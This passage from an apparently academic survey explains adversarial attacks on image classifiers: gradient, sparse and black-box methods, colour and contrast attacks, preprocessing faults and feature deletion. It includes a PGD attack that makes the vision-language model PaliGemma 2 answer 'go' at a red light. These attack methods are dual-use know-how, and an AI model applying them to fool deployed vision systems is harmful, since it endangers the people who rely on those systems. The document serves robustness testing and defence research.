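The first term is the squared L2 norm of the change to the image, which keeps the image close to the original. The second term pushes the image towards t, the wrong label the attacker wants. If Zᵢ is the network's score for class i, then f in the second term is the highest score among the other classes minus Zₜ, or zero once Zₜ is the highest.

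The constant c sets the balance between keeping the change small and producing the wrong label. On MNIST, values below 0.1 rarely produced the wrong label, while values above 1 always did but changed the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore searched for the smallest c that worked, using 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 optimisation steps in each. One image can take up to 200,000 steps, whereas FGSM takes one. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes this trade-off between attack strength and computation.

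Much of the attack's strength comes from using the scores instead of the confidences. When a network's confidence is very high, it barely changes as the image changes, so the slopes are too close to zero to guide the search. For one loss based on confidences, the average slope was about a millionth near the original image and one half near the adversarial example. Carlini and Wagner tried seven formulas for f, and the worst produced perturbations three times as large as the best.

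Defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, failed against the new attack on every image. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) attributes this to the switch from confidences to scores.

Random starts help here as well. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) places each new start half as far from the original image as the closest adversarial example found so far, and notes that extra starts matter most for models trained to be robust.

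### Changing a few pixels a lot

Instead of making small changes to many pixels, a sparse attack may change only K pixels but can give each of them any colour. Setting pixels to zero is a special case. Early sparse attacks include the one-pixel attack and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). JSMA looks for a pair of pixels that will raise the score of the chosen wrong class while lowering the others, changes them, and repeats until the label flips or it reaches the limit on changes.

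Carlini and Wagner's sparse attack starts with every pixel free to change. It runs their L2 attack, freezes the pixels that contributed least, and repeats with the remaining pixels until the attack fails. It then keeps the last set of pixels for which the attack succeeded.

Counting changed pixels is awkward for gradient methods, because a count jumps from 0 to 1 and has no useful slope. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replaced the count with a smooth version:

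Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001

A change of 0.5 contributes 0.996, nearly a full count, while a change of 0.01 contributes only 0.09. The attack lowers this sum and the margin together. After each step, it resets to zero any change smaller than a threshold, which it raises while the image is misclassified and lowers otherwise.

Anyone reporting K needs to specify whether it counts input features or pixels. Cinà and colleagues count input features, of which a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, while Carlini and Wagner count its 1,024 pixels. Each pixel has three features, so "twenty changes" can mean twenty pixels or as few as seven.

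A deeper problem is that slopes describe tiny changes, whereas turning a dark pixel white is a large one. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) measured the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of changing one pixel. It was only 0.10 to 0.28 for nine CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public collection of models used to compare robustness, and −0.21 to 0.04 for ImageNet models. In two of the ImageNet models, changing the pixels that looked most harmful slightly raised the margin on average. The slopes were better at predicting which way to change a pixel's colour. On the nine CIFAR-10 models, pushing each colour channel to the extreme that its slope indicated gave the best of the eight possible extreme colours in 26% to 36% of cases, against 12.5% by chance.

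As a result, no single older method is a reliable test. Sparse-RS doesn't use gradients. It swaps pixels at random, gives them random extreme colours, and keeps a swap only if the loss improves for the attacker. With 50 changed pixels on one ImageNet model, it left 40.3% of images correctly classified, while a sparse form of PGD, which is gradient-based, left 30.5%. Sparse-RS was the stronger attack on two models that had been trained against sparse PGD, leaving 35% to 61% of images correctly classified compared with 75% to 84% for sparse PGD, so a tester using only sparse PGD would have greatly overrated those two models.

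The 2026 paper combines the approaches by using the gradient to pick candidate pixels and colours, then keeping a change only if it makes the model's actual output worse. In 17 of 18 settings, its attack was stronger than the standard bundle of three sparse attacks or within one percentage point of it, with less than half the maximum computation. Its results also weaken the claim by Cinà and colleagues that σ-zero outperformed all competing sparse attacks. On the RobustBench CIFAR-10 models, at the fixed budgets used for testing, σ-zero and an older method left 1.8 to 5.8 times as many images unbroken as the bundle did.

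*Lp-norm Distortion-Efficient Adversarial Attack* (2024) notes that defences can disrupt faint changes spread over every pixel more easily than sparse changes, which are usually easy to see. Its attack, a compromise between the two, left 47% of the pixels in MNIST digits unchanged and reduced the L2 norm by 8.1% compared with earlier attacks.

### Attacking without the model's weights

An attacker with black-box access has no gradient to compute. There are three main ways around this, and they fail under different conditions.

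| Method | What the attacker needs | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer | A substitute model that resembles the target | Differences in training or preprocessing |
| Score search | Scores or confidences for many altered copies | Query limits, rounded or hidden scores |
| Label search | Only the winning label, but usually more queries | Query limits, answers that vary at random |

In a transfer attack, the attacker runs PGD or a similar method on a substitute model, which may be a public model or one the attacker has trained on the target's outputs. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018) describes how the attacker can get more from each output by using the substitute's gradients to choose which images to send to the target next.

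The success of a transfer attack depends heavily on the choice of substitute. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of PGD to attack their robust CIFAR-10 network, which had a clean accuracy of 87.3%. Accuracy fell to 50.0% when they used the network's own gradients, to 64.2% when they made the images on a separately trained copy, and to 86.0% when they made them on a network of the same design but with ordinary training. The last attack had almost no effect, so a transfer test with a poor substitute can make a vulnerable classifier look safe. Carlini and Wagner improved transfer by requiring the substitute to score the wrong class well above the others, which leaves some room for differences between the models.

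When gradients aren't available, a score search queries the classifier to find how changes to the input affect its score. The simplest version raises one input feature at a time slightly and measures any change in the score. For a network with 150,528 input features, estimating a single gradient this way takes at least that many queries. Practical attacks therefore change many pixels at once, in random directions or in blocks, and keep the changes that help.

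An attack takes far fewer tries if it keeps only the changes that help. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* works through an idealised case in which the attacker may change 20 of 1,024 pixels, 50 pixels are helpful, and the attack needs ten of those. Blind guessing would succeed at most about once in 70 million tries, while a search that keeps each improvement needs about 300.

Rounding the scores also helps for this reason. In the 10,000-pixel example, moving one pixel by two steps changes the score by 0.00008, and moving every pixel up or down at random by the same amount typically changes it by 0.008. If the service reports scores to two decimal places, the attacker will often see no change and have to try larger, more visible alterations.

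In a label search, the attacker starts with an image that already gets a wrong label, perhaps a photograph of something else, and blends it with the original. The attacker repeatedly halves the range of blends to find the point where the label is about to change back. The attacker then tries small random changes around that point to find which directions keep the wrong label, and moves along them towards the original.

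Query limits slow down both kinds of search, but not transfer attacks. Rounding pixels to whole brightness steps, as ordinary image files do, is a weaker obstacle than it looks. If the attacker in the example needs to shift the score by 0.1, moving all 10,000 pixels by about a quarter of a step would be enough, but rounding would erase every change. Moving 2,550 pixels by one whole step shifts the score by the same amount, and those changes survive rounding.

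Carlini and Wagner found much the same in practice. Rounding slightly weakened their attacks, but a search that adjusted one pixel value at a time always restored them. In an extreme case, they changed a network's label for ImageNet photographs by altering only the last binary digit of each pixel value, a change of one brightness step.

How much compression weakens an attack depends on the method of attack. An attacker who queries the complete service gets results that already include the effect of compression, so the search favours changes that survive it. An attacker who uses a substitute model has to put a similar compression step in front of it, and the attack is less effective if they guess that step wrongly. A tester measuring how much protection compression gives should therefore use an attack that takes compression into account.

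### Choosing the whole ranking

In most targeted attacks, the attacker chooses one wrong label. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Formed by Iteratively Learning Linear Combinations* (Paniagua, Savadikar and Wu, 2025) introduces RisingAttacK, which lets the attacker choose the classifier's top K labels and their order. For example, an attacker could make the classifier return "car", "tree" and "table" as its top three labels for a photograph of a dog. This matters for services that use several of a classifier's guesses, and for detectors that only check whether the first guess has changed.

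RisingAttacK needs white-box access. At each step it computes the slope of every relevant class score with respect to every input feature, and uses these slopes to approximate the network as linear around the current image. It then expresses the desired ranking as a list of linear conditions, such as "the score for car must exceed the score for tree", and looks for the smallest change that satisfies them all.

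Solving this directly would involve about 150,000 unknowns. Most directions in that space do not affect the conditions, so the method uses a standard matrix decomposition to keep only those that do. For a ranking of 30 labels, this leaves about 180 directions. The perturbation is a weighted sum of these directions, and the method repeats the calculation for 30 or 60 steps as the network's slopes change.

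Paniagua and colleagues tested four ImageNet models on 1,000 photographs that all four classified correctly, with five random lists of target labels for each photograph. On ResNet-50, a widely used network, 60 steps of the attack produced a chosen top label in 99.9% of attempts. The changes had an average L∞ norm of 0.0064, less than two brightness levels. The attack produced all 30 chosen top labels in 66.4% of attempts, with a norm of 0.0511, or about 13 brightness levels. The previous best method, QuadAttacK, did so in 20.8% of attempts, with changes more than twice as large.

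The paper's conclusion that RisingAttacK consistently beats QuadAttacK depends on how it combines success rate with perturbation size. Its overall measure multiplies the ratio of the two attacks' success rates by the average ratio of their perturbation sizes, counting sizes only for successful attempts. On ViT-B, a newer type of network, RisingAttacK put five chosen labels in order in 57.1% of attempts and QuadAttacK did so in 99.8%, yet RisingAttacK scored higher overall because its successful perturbations were smaller. A tester who wants to know whether an attack is possible would prefer QuadAttacK in that case.

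North Carolina State University's press release, *New Attack Can Make AI ‘See’ Whatever You Want*, claims more than the experiments showed. It says the technique works against all of the most widely used computer vision systems, but the experiments covered four public models with known weights and didn't include any commercial service. It also says the attack finds an image's key visual features, such as those that identify a car, but the calculation works on input features, and the directions it finds need not match any part of a car that a person could point to.

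### When the label is a decision

Newer systems often replace the fixed list of labels with a vision-language model, which takes a picture and a question and answers in words. In January 2026, NVIDIA tested whether an old attack still works on one such model, PaliGemma 2, which anyone can download. Given an unaltered picture of a red traffic light and the question "should I stop or go?", the model answered "stop".

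The attack was PGD with white-box access. A language model scores every word or word fragment that could come next, and in this set-up it always outputs the one with the highest score. The attack could therefore treat "stop" and "go" as two classes and raise the score for "go" relative to "stop". After four steps, "stop" still led by 13.1 to 11.8. After eight, "go" led by 13.3 to 9.1, and after twenty, by 13.7 to 5.6. Most of the change came from the falling score for "stop", much as an attack on an ordinary classifier can succeed by lowering the correct class's score.

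The same procedure also made the model output "eject". Software that accepts only "stop" or "go" would reject that output but would still accept the incorrect "go".

This test used one picture and one question, so it shows that the attack is possible but doesn't give a success rate. It also assumed that the attacker controls every pixel. That assumption is more realistic for a program that reads screenshots, because an advertiser controls every pixel of a banner. NVIDIA also tried a printed-style patch and found it so sensitive to exact placement that it would probably fail as a real sticker. Optimising a patch over many random shifts, rotations and brightness levels makes it more robust.

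### Why classifiers respond to faint patterns

The combined effect of many small changes explains how a faint pattern can move a score, but not why training would produce weights that respond to it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that these patterns reflect real differences between classes. Photographs of cats and dogs, for example, differ in ways that people don't notice, and a classifier trained only to be accurate will use any difference that helps.

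"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" calls these patterns "non-robust features". Here "feature" has a third meaning, which is any quantity that a program can compute from an image. A feature is useful if it tends to go with the correct label. A useful feature is robust if it still tends to go with that label after the worst perturbation within the budget, and non-robust if an attacker can reverse the connection.

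Their main experiment tested whether such patterns carry real information. They took training images from CIFAR-10, chose a wrong label for each, and added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network return that label. They then replaced each image's original label with the wrong one. To a person, the whole collection looked mislabelled, and a clear picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

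The new network classified 63.3% of the ordinary photographs correctly when the wrong labels had been random, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. On a simplified version of ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9%. These results suggest that the perturbations were not just meaningless quirks of the first network, since the new one should then have learned nothing useful from them.

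Some visible information may have leaked into the random labels. Ilyas and colleagues report that Gabriel Goh measured this leakage and found that it could account for a small amount of the accuracy. Leakage is a weaker explanation for the result of a second experiment, which gave every class one fixed wrong label, so that all dogs, for example, were labeled as cats. A network relying on visible features would learn to call real dogs cats and score badly on the test. The new network still got 43.7% right, so it must have learned from the perturbations.

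This account could also explain why attacks transfer. Two networks trained on similar pictures will probably pick up similar patterns, so a perturbation that reverses one of those patterns will affect both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled images. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by adversarial examples from the original network. This result fits the explanation, though five designs are a small sample.

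The main reply came from Preetum Nakkiran, who showed that some adversarial examples are bugs. He constructed perturbations that fool one network but don't transfer to others, and a new network trained on the perturbed images doesn't learn to classify ordinary images well. These perturbations exploit quirks of the attacked network rather than patterns in the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept this. They say their results show that useful but fragile patterns are one cause of adversarial examples, without ruling out others. They add that Nakkiran's result supports their account of transfer, since the examples that didn't transfer also carried no useful information.

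The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much of the problem each cause explains, which the experiments don't settle. Either cause alone can make a classifier fail. If the fragile patterns are useful, more ordinary training data won't stop the classifier from using them, because they help with that data too. It has to be trained not to use them, which can reduce accuracy. Because some errors are specific to one network, a classifier that resists every attack transferred from other networks may still fail when the tester uses the classifier's own gradients.

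## Changing brightness, contrast and the scale of pixel values

An attacker can also change an image's label by applying one rule to the whole picture, such as lowering the contrast, which any phone can do. The pixel values may change by far more than the few brightness steps allowed in attacks that work out a separate change for each pixel. People still recognise the picture because they are used to seeing the same things in bright and dim light.

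### One rule for every pixel

The simplest rule replaces each pixel value x with

x′ = a·x + c

The multiplier a changes the contrast and the constant c shifts the brightness. With c = 0, a multiplier below 1 also darkens the picture. Photo editors often keep a middle grey m fixed instead, by setting c = (1 − a)·m. Results outside the 0–1 range are clipped.

For a linear classifier, the new score is

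s′ = a·(w·x) + c·(sum of the weights) + b

The multiplier a shrinks w·x, the part of the score that comes from the image, but does not change b. Suppose w·x = 0.6 and b = −0.4, so the score is +0.2. Cutting the contrast to 60% changes the score to 0.36 − 0.4 = −0.04, which flips the label. The score reaches zero at a = 0.4/0.6 = 2/3, so any multiplier below that gives the wrong label. An attacker could find one without gradients by trying very few contrast settings.

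As the contrast falls, every image's score moves towards b, so the label increasingly depends on the sign of b. If b is positive, lowering the contrast can never flip a positive label. The effect of c depends on the sum of the weights. In the four-pixel example, the weights (2, 1, −1 and −2) add up to zero, so brightening the whole picture wouldn't change the score until some pixels were clipped.

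A gamma curve, x′ = x^γ, leaves black and white unchanged and shifts the greys between them. With those four weights, an image with pixel values (0.45, 0.3, 0.1, 0.25) also has w·x = 0.6. Squaring every value (γ = 2) darkens the greys and again brings the score to −0.04. Taking square roots (γ = 0.5) brightens them and gives a score of 0.17, so the label stays the same.

### Why the constants in a network matter

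Many image networks alternate weighted sums with an operation called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If every input to a weighted sum halves, the sum halves, and so does the output of the ReLU. In a network that adds no constants along the way, halving the pixel values therefore halves every class score:

f(a·x) = a·f(x), for any a > 0

Dimming an image keeps the class scores in the same order in a network with zero bias, so the top class stays the same. Geng, Ye and colleagues prove this for several common designs in *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias* (2022). The confidences move closer together, though, so a service that rejects low-confidence answers might still reject the answer for the dimmed image.

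Most networks add constants, called biases, which don't change when the pixel values are scaled. A lemma in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) implies that multiplying the image by *a* has the same effect on the ranking of the classes as dividing every bias by *a*. For example, dimming a picture to a tenth of its brightness affects the ranking in the same way as making every bias ten times larger.

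Batch normalisation layers cause the same problem. They subtract a mean stored during training, divide by a stored standard deviation, and add a learned constant. Subtracting a channel mean during preprocessing also acts as a bias, so it removes a bias-free network's protection. Even without that step, the network is protected only against multiplication, and adding a constant c to every pixel can still change the label.

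Geng and colleagues trained networks with and without biases and multiplied the test images by smaller and smaller numbers:

| Test images and network | a = 1 | a = 0.25 | a = 0.1 | a = 0.01 | Without biases, any a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 88.1% | 87.1% | 79.5% | 16.3% | 88.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, small convolutional | 89.1% | 67.1% | 24.2% | 10.0% | 89.0% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 67.6% | 19.9% | 4.2% | 1.0% | 67.3% |
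| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 75.4% | 66.7% | 47.3% | 0.2% | 73.8% |

Removing the biases lowered accuracy by about 1.6 percentage points on unaltered ImageNet photographs and by almost nothing elsewhere. When trained on dimmed images, the ordinary networks were roughly as accurate as the bias-free ones for multipliers from 0.25 down to 0.01, but they still did poorly at 0.001.

An attacker who uploads files can't use the most extreme settings. An ordinary image file stores brightness as whole numbers, so a multiplier of 0.01 leaves at most four levels and 0.001 turns the picture black. At small enough multipliers, rounding would make the bias-free networks fail too.

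Fashion-MNIST has ten equally common kinds of clothing, so a network that gave every picture the same label would be 10% accurate. Geng and colleagues found that leading networks strongly favour particular classes when given a completely black image. Submitting a black image may therefore show an attacker which label a network will give very dark pictures.

### When the software sends the wrong numbers

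The same arithmetic explains accidental failures. A model may work well in the laboratory but fail in the finished product because the pixel values it receives there are prepared differently. *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) calls such faults silent because the model still runs and returns plausible answers.

If the program omits the division by 255, a red value of 128 reaches an ImageNet model as (128 − 0.485)/0.229, or about 557, instead of 0.07. In the linear example, b becomes negligible, so images with w·x between 0 and 0.4 change from negative to positive. Dividing by 255 twice has the opposite effect, multiplying the image by about 0.004. In that range, Geng and colleagues' ordinary ImageNet network was effectively guessing, with an accuracy of 0.2% at 0.01 and 0.1% at 0.001.

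Other mismatches are easier to miss. Some models, including MobileNet v2, are designed for pixel values from −1 to 1. Sending them values from 0 to 1 has the same effect as halving the contrast and fading black to mid-grey. *ML-EXray* (2021), which tested image classifiers on phones, reports that this lowered accuracy by up to 20%.

Using the wrong mean or standard deviation also works like a contrast change. *Adapters Strike Back* (2024) describes two common conventions, which use either the ImageNet constants or 0.5 for every mean and standard deviation. Using 0.5 with a model that expects the ImageNet constants cuts the contrast of the red channel to 0.229/0.5, or 46%. CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, has its own constants, and *COOkeD* (2025) lists its red standard deviation as 0.269. Using CLIP's constants with the same ImageNet model leaves 85% of the red channel's contrast,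 and a tester could easily take the small loss of accuracy for normal variation.

Colour channels get swapped because software libraries order them differently. OpenCV, a widely used image library, returns blue, green and red by default, while TensorFlow and PyTorch use red, green and blue, as *Frustrated with Replicating Claims of a Shared Model?* (2018) explains. *ML-EXray* measured a loss of 7% to 19% from the swap. Even with the right order, different decoders can produce slightly different pixel values from the same JPEG file, and *SysNoise* (2023) found that changing the decoder after training lowered accuracy.

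| Fault | How it shows in test results | How an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0–255 values sent to a model that expects 0–1 | Accuracy may fall close to guessing, with many images getting the same label | Little if staff notice, but more if the fault affects only one file type or upload route |
| 0–1 values sent to a model that expects −1 to 1 | Accuracy is well below the published figure, and pale or dark pictures may do worst | Many margins are smaller, so a milder change can flip the label |
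| Wrong mean or standard deviation | Accuracy is often only slightly low | The same, and the fault may last longer |
| Swapped colour channels | Errors fall mostly on classes that differ in colour, while grey pictures are unaffected | Pictures that depend on red or blue may pass without any alteration |

The last column follows from the arithmetic, since neither *ML-EXray* nor Li and colleagues tested an attacker.

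The most direct check is to run the same picture through the deployed software and the original training software, then compare the numbers that reach the model. *ML-EXray* automates this comparison, and Li and colleagues also advise comparing with the original model first. If no original is available, the tester can compare each channel's mean and variance with the training values stored in the model's batch normalisation layers. Halving the contrast divides the variance at the first such layer by about four. A brightness shift barely changes the variance there, so the tester should check the means as well.

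Li and colleagues gave an AI agent 162 faulty vision models to diagnose. It reported no fault in 12 of them, and none of those 12 had stored statistics that matched its normal behaviour. Retraining is a poor substitute for finding the fault. When the colour channels were reversed, retraining a ResNet-50 on 500 labelled images recovered only 18% of the lost accuracy, and the same retraining made a newer type of network worse.

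Testers should make these checks on their own software before running any attack, because a mismatch in that software can make a good classifier look inaccurate and easy to fool.

### Fixed, random and worst-case shifts

Published accuracies under brightness and contrast changes are hard to compare because researchers choose the settings in different ways. The most common benchmarks, CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C, apply each alteration at fixed severity levels.

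Mild fixed shifts do little harm. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026), a CIFAR-10 model stayed at least 90% accurate at the three lowest brightness severities and the lowest contrast severity. Adjusting the model to the incoming images, which is meant to help with such shifts, lowered its accuracy in these cases.

Stronger contrast changes reduce accuracy more. *Technical note on: Zero-Training Feature-Space Alignment via Information Geometry* (2026) compares eight methods on CIFAR-10-C. With a ResNet-50, their accuracy ranged from 66% to 71% at contrast severity 2 and from 54% to 62% at severity 3. With DINOv3, a newer model, seven of the methods scored 74% to 84% at severity 2 and 70% to 80% at severity 3, while the eighth scored about 18% at both. On ImageNet-C, *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that CLIP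 classified 55.0% of images correctly under brightness changes but only 17.6% under contrast changes. CLIP's accuracy averaged 25.7% across 15 kinds of alteration.

Random tests draw a new setting for each image. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) draws the contrast multiplier uniformly from 0.1 to 1.9. In the linear example, where the label flips when the multiplier is below 2/3, a single draw would flip it 31% of the time, but an attacker who chose the multiplier could always flip it. Ten draws would include at least one flip 98% of the time. The same paper describes its brightness change as adding 0.3 to 1.7, but a range centred on 1 makes more sense as a multiplier, so anyone repeating the test should check the code.

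A worst-case test searches the allowed range for the setting that does most harm to each image. *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (2022) did this for ImageNet models:

| Training | Unaltered | Brightness | Contrast | Saturation | Hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 69.2% | 71.8% | 72.5% | 50.9% |
| Adversarial training on per-pixel attacks | 62.4% | 53.6% | 55.9% | 58.4% | 38.1% |
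| The paper's training on several kinds of attack | 60.0% | 57.7% | 58.1% | 58.1% | 51.0% |

Adversarial training on per-pixel attacks gave no extra protection here. The worst brightness setting lowered the adversarially trained model's accuracy by 8.8 percentage points, compared with 6.9 for the ordinary model. Changing the hue, which shifts colours around the colour wheel, did by far the most damage to both models.

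The ordinary model's 71.8% under worst-case contrast can't be compared directly with CLIP's 17.6% under a fixed shift, because both the models and the ranges of settings differ. A worst-case search over mild settings can do less harm than one severe setting, so a test report needs to give the range of a and c as well as the method of choosing them.

A test should also report results by class. *Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations* (2026) found that brightening Fashion-MNIST images helped a small network recognise trousers, which it attributes to the gap between the legs. Brightening would therefore be a poor way to make that network miss trousers.

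### One colour function for the whole picture

Contrast and brightness give an attacker only two numbers to adjust. Laidlaw and Feizi, in *Functional Adversarial Attacks* (2019), allow any function f that maps old colours to new ones, provided that it treats every pixel alike:

(x₁, …, xₙ) → (f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

Two pixels that had the same colour before the attack still match afterwards, so the attack mostly preserves shading and the outlines of objects. This is why a large uniform change can be harder to notice than a small change that varies from pixel to pixel. To avoid strange pictures, f may not move any colour further than a set amount, and it must move similar colours in similar ways. For example, if green becomes lighter, yellow-green should too.

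The ReColorAdv attack places a grid of points in the space of possible colours and chooses a new colour for each point. It interpolates the colours between the points, then adjusts the new colours with projected gradient descent (PGD) to make the classifier fail. Each red, green and blue value may change by about 25 of the 255 steps, roughly three times the usual per-pixel limit of 8. Earlier attacks that shift hue and saturation, or invert the colours as some of Alecci and colleagues' tests did, are special cases with a much simpler mapping from old colours to new ones.

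On CIFAR-10, ReColorAdv cut the accuracy of an undefended network from 92.2% to 3.0%. Converting every picture to greyscale before classifying it didn't help, because the attack could still change how light each colour was. With greyscale conversion, accuracy was 88.3% without an attack and 4.1% with one.

Combining the colour function with small per-pixel changes makes the attack much stronger. Laidlaw and Feizi prove that the combination can produce images that neither part can produce alone. Suppose an attacker may darken a picture by up to 10% and then change each pixel by up to 8 steps. Darkening a pixel from 200 to 180 changes it by 20 steps, which exceeds the per-pixel limit. If the attacker then raises one other pixel by 8 steps, no single multiplier can produce the whole change.

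They also attacked a network that had been hardened with TRADES, a form of adversarial training designed for per-pixel attacks:

| Attack on the TRADES network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 84.4% |
| Colour function, in red, green and blue values | 81.3% |
| Colour function, in CIELUV | 59.2% |
| Per-pixel changes of up to 8 steps | 53.6% |
| CIELUV colour function and per-pixel changes | 22.0% |
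| Both, plus small shifts in pixel position | 5.7% |

CIELUV is a colour system in which distances roughly match how different two colours look to people. Testing the colour attack only in red, green and blue would have made this network look almost immune to it. Part of the drop to 22.0% is unsurprising, because an attacker who combines two budgets can alter the image in more ways than with either one alone.

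The evidence that people wouldn't notice the combined attack is weaker. Laidlaw and Feizi measured visibility with LPIPS, a formula that compares how a neural network responds to two images, and found that combining the attacks barely raised the LPIPS distance. But this distance can be small even when the change in brightness is obvious. *Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ1-Distance Predicates* (2025) reports that halving a picture's brightness changed its pixel values by about 50% and visibly damaged its quality, yet gave an LPIPS distance of only 0.13.

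### Changing the style of a picture

An attack can also apply the rule a·x + c inside a network. In *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack by Style Perturbation*, Xu, Tao and colleagues (2021) pass a picture through the first layers of a trained network to produce a stack of grids, called channels, each of which responds to some feature of the picture. The attack changes the mean and spread of each channel separately but keeps the pattern of high and low values within it. The mean and spread largely capture style, such as vivid or pale colours and sharp or soft outlines, while the pattern captures the content.

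An attacker can't submit these inner values to a classifier, so a second network, the decoder, turns them back into a picture. Xu and colleagues trained it on pairs of images from the same class, treating the differences within each pair as differences of style. The attack then uses gradients to search for changes in mean and spread that make the classifier fail on the decoded picture.

The style attack changes pixel values much more than per-pixel attacks do. In four published examples, the largest change to a single value was between 121 and 192 on a 255-step scale. Defences built for small pixel changes offered little protection. A CIFAR-10 model with adversarial training classified 77.8% of unaltered images correctly, but 41.4% under PGD and 7.1% under the style attack. Its accuracy was 77.4% when images passed through the decoder without a change of style, so the decoder itself wasn't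 causing the errors.

Xu and colleagues tested whether the altered images looked natural by showing 110 people pairs of original and altered images for three seconds each and asking which was more realistic. People chose the altered image 41.9% of the time on average, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the difference. That average includes very weak versions of the attack. At the strongest setting, which cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 78% to 5%, people chose the altered image 36% of the time.

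The participants judged realism and weren't asked to name the object, so the study doesn't show whether the altered images kept their correct labels.

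## Zeroing pixels and removing parts of the image

In feature deletion, an attacker wipes out some pixels completely and leaves the others unchanged, whereas lowering the contrast weakens every pixel's effect on the score by the same factor. Deletion can also happen by accident, when part of a camera sensor fails or mud splashes onto a road sign. The harm depends on which pixels disappear and what replaces them, so a full description of a test includes both, along with the percentage of pixels deleted.

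### Choosing the pixels to delete

Globerson and Roweis set out the main early theory in *Nightmare at Test Time* (2006). They considered losses such as dead camera pixels and spam that no longer contains the words a filter learned to look for. They asked how to train a classifier for the worst case, rather than trying to guess how features would go missing. In the worst case, an opponent who knows the classifier deletes the K features from each image whose loss does the most harm.

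The classifier is linear. Let y be +1 if the correct label is positive and −1 if it is negative. Each input feature then adds y·w·x to the margin, where w is its weight and x its value, and setting x to zero removes that amount. Zeroing one feature doesn't change what the others contribute, so the most harmful way to zero K features is to choose those with the largest y·w·x.

Suppose six pixels contribute 0.9, 0.5, 0.25, 0.15, −0.2 and −0.4, and the constant b is zero. The score is 1.2, and the attacker may delete two pixels:

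| Contributions deleted | Score afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 (the worst pair) | −0.2 |
| 0.9 and 0.25 (the next worst) | 0.05 |
| A random pair, on average | 0.8 |
| −0.2 and −0.4 | 1.8 |

Only 1 of the 15 pairs flips the label. An attacker who picked a pair at random would succeed about 7% of the time, and would succeed at least once in ten such tries about half the time. Deleting the last two pixels moves the score towards the correct label, because they were pulling it towards the wrong one.

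In a real image, a random selection of pixels is much less likely to be the worst set. An MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and there are more than 10⁷⁹ ways to choose 50 of them. An attacker who knows the weights of a linear classifier can find the worst set by sorting 784 numbers, one for each pixel. In a neural network, the pixels' effects depend on one another, so sorting may not find the worst set. Multiplying each pixel's value by its slope gives a rough ranking, but slopes predict the effect of large changes poorly, as the tests of sparse attacks showed.

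Ginodi's 2010 thesis, *Gaussian Robust Classification*, links feature deletion to the Hamming distance, which counts the positions where two lists differ. Between the original and altered inputs, this count is the L0 norm of the perturbation. K, the limit on how many features can be deleted, is therefore an L0 budget with the added restriction that the attacker can't choose the new values.

### Training for the worst deletion

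Many linear classifiers learn by minimising the hinge loss, which is 1 minus the margin, or zero if the margin is at least 1. Globerson and Roweis used the margin that remains after the worst deletion:

worst-case loss = max(0, 1 − y·(w·x) + s)

w·x is the sum of all the features' contributions, and s is the sum of the K largest. In the example, the ordinary hinge loss is zero because the margin of 1.2 exceeds 1. With K = 2, s is 1.4 and the worst-case loss is 1.2. Six equal contributions of 0.2 would also give a score of 1.2, but deleting any two would leave 0.8, so the worst-case loss would be 0.2. Training on this loss therefore favours classifiers that rely a little on each of many pixels.

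Their training method, FDROP, minimises the total worst-case loss over the training images, plus the usual penalty on large weights. The difficulty is that the worst pixels to delete change whenever the weights change. Globerson and Roweis got around this with a standard result from linear programming. The sum of the K largest contributions equals the smallest value, over all thresholds z, of

K·z + (the total amount by which contributions exceed z)

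In the example, z = 0.5 gives 2 × 0.5 + 0.4 = 1.4, which is the right answer, and no threshold gives a lower value. FDROP can then adjust the thresholds and weights together in a single quadratic program, which standard software solves efficiently. This requires roughly one extra variable for every pixel of every training image. With 100 training images of 784 pixels, that is about 78,000 variables. The ordinary linear support vector machine (SVM) used for comparison needs fewer than 900.

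Globerson and Roweis tested FDROP on 12 pairs of MNIST digits, such as 4 and 9, for which an SVM had an error rate above 5%. They trained each classifier on 50 images per digit, then deleted between 0 and 150 pixels from each test image. They repeated the experiment with 20 random samples of images. FDROP's error rate rose less than the SVM's as they deleted more pixels.

FDROP is designed for the worst case, but the test deleted pixels at random. The result therefore shows that FDROP helps against accidental loss, not how well it resists an attacker who chooses the pixels. Deleting 150 of 784 pixels at random removes 19% of w·x on average, the same as cutting the contrast to 81%. In the six-pixel example, deleting the worst pair removed more than the whole score.

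The best setting for K also reflects this mismatch. For 4s and 7s with 50 pixels deleted at random, the error was lowest when FDROP was trained to withstand only 25 deletions. Globerson and Roweis chose K separately for each level of damage, using extra images with the same number of pixels missing. An operator who doesn't know how many pixels will go missing couldn't tune K so well.

In their pictures of the worst deletions, some digits may no longer match their original labels. With 50 pixels deleted, a 5 looked like a 3, an 8 like a 5, and a 9 like a 7. MNIST digits are white on black, so zeroing pixels can only erase parts of a stroke, which can turn an 8 into a 3 but not the reverse.

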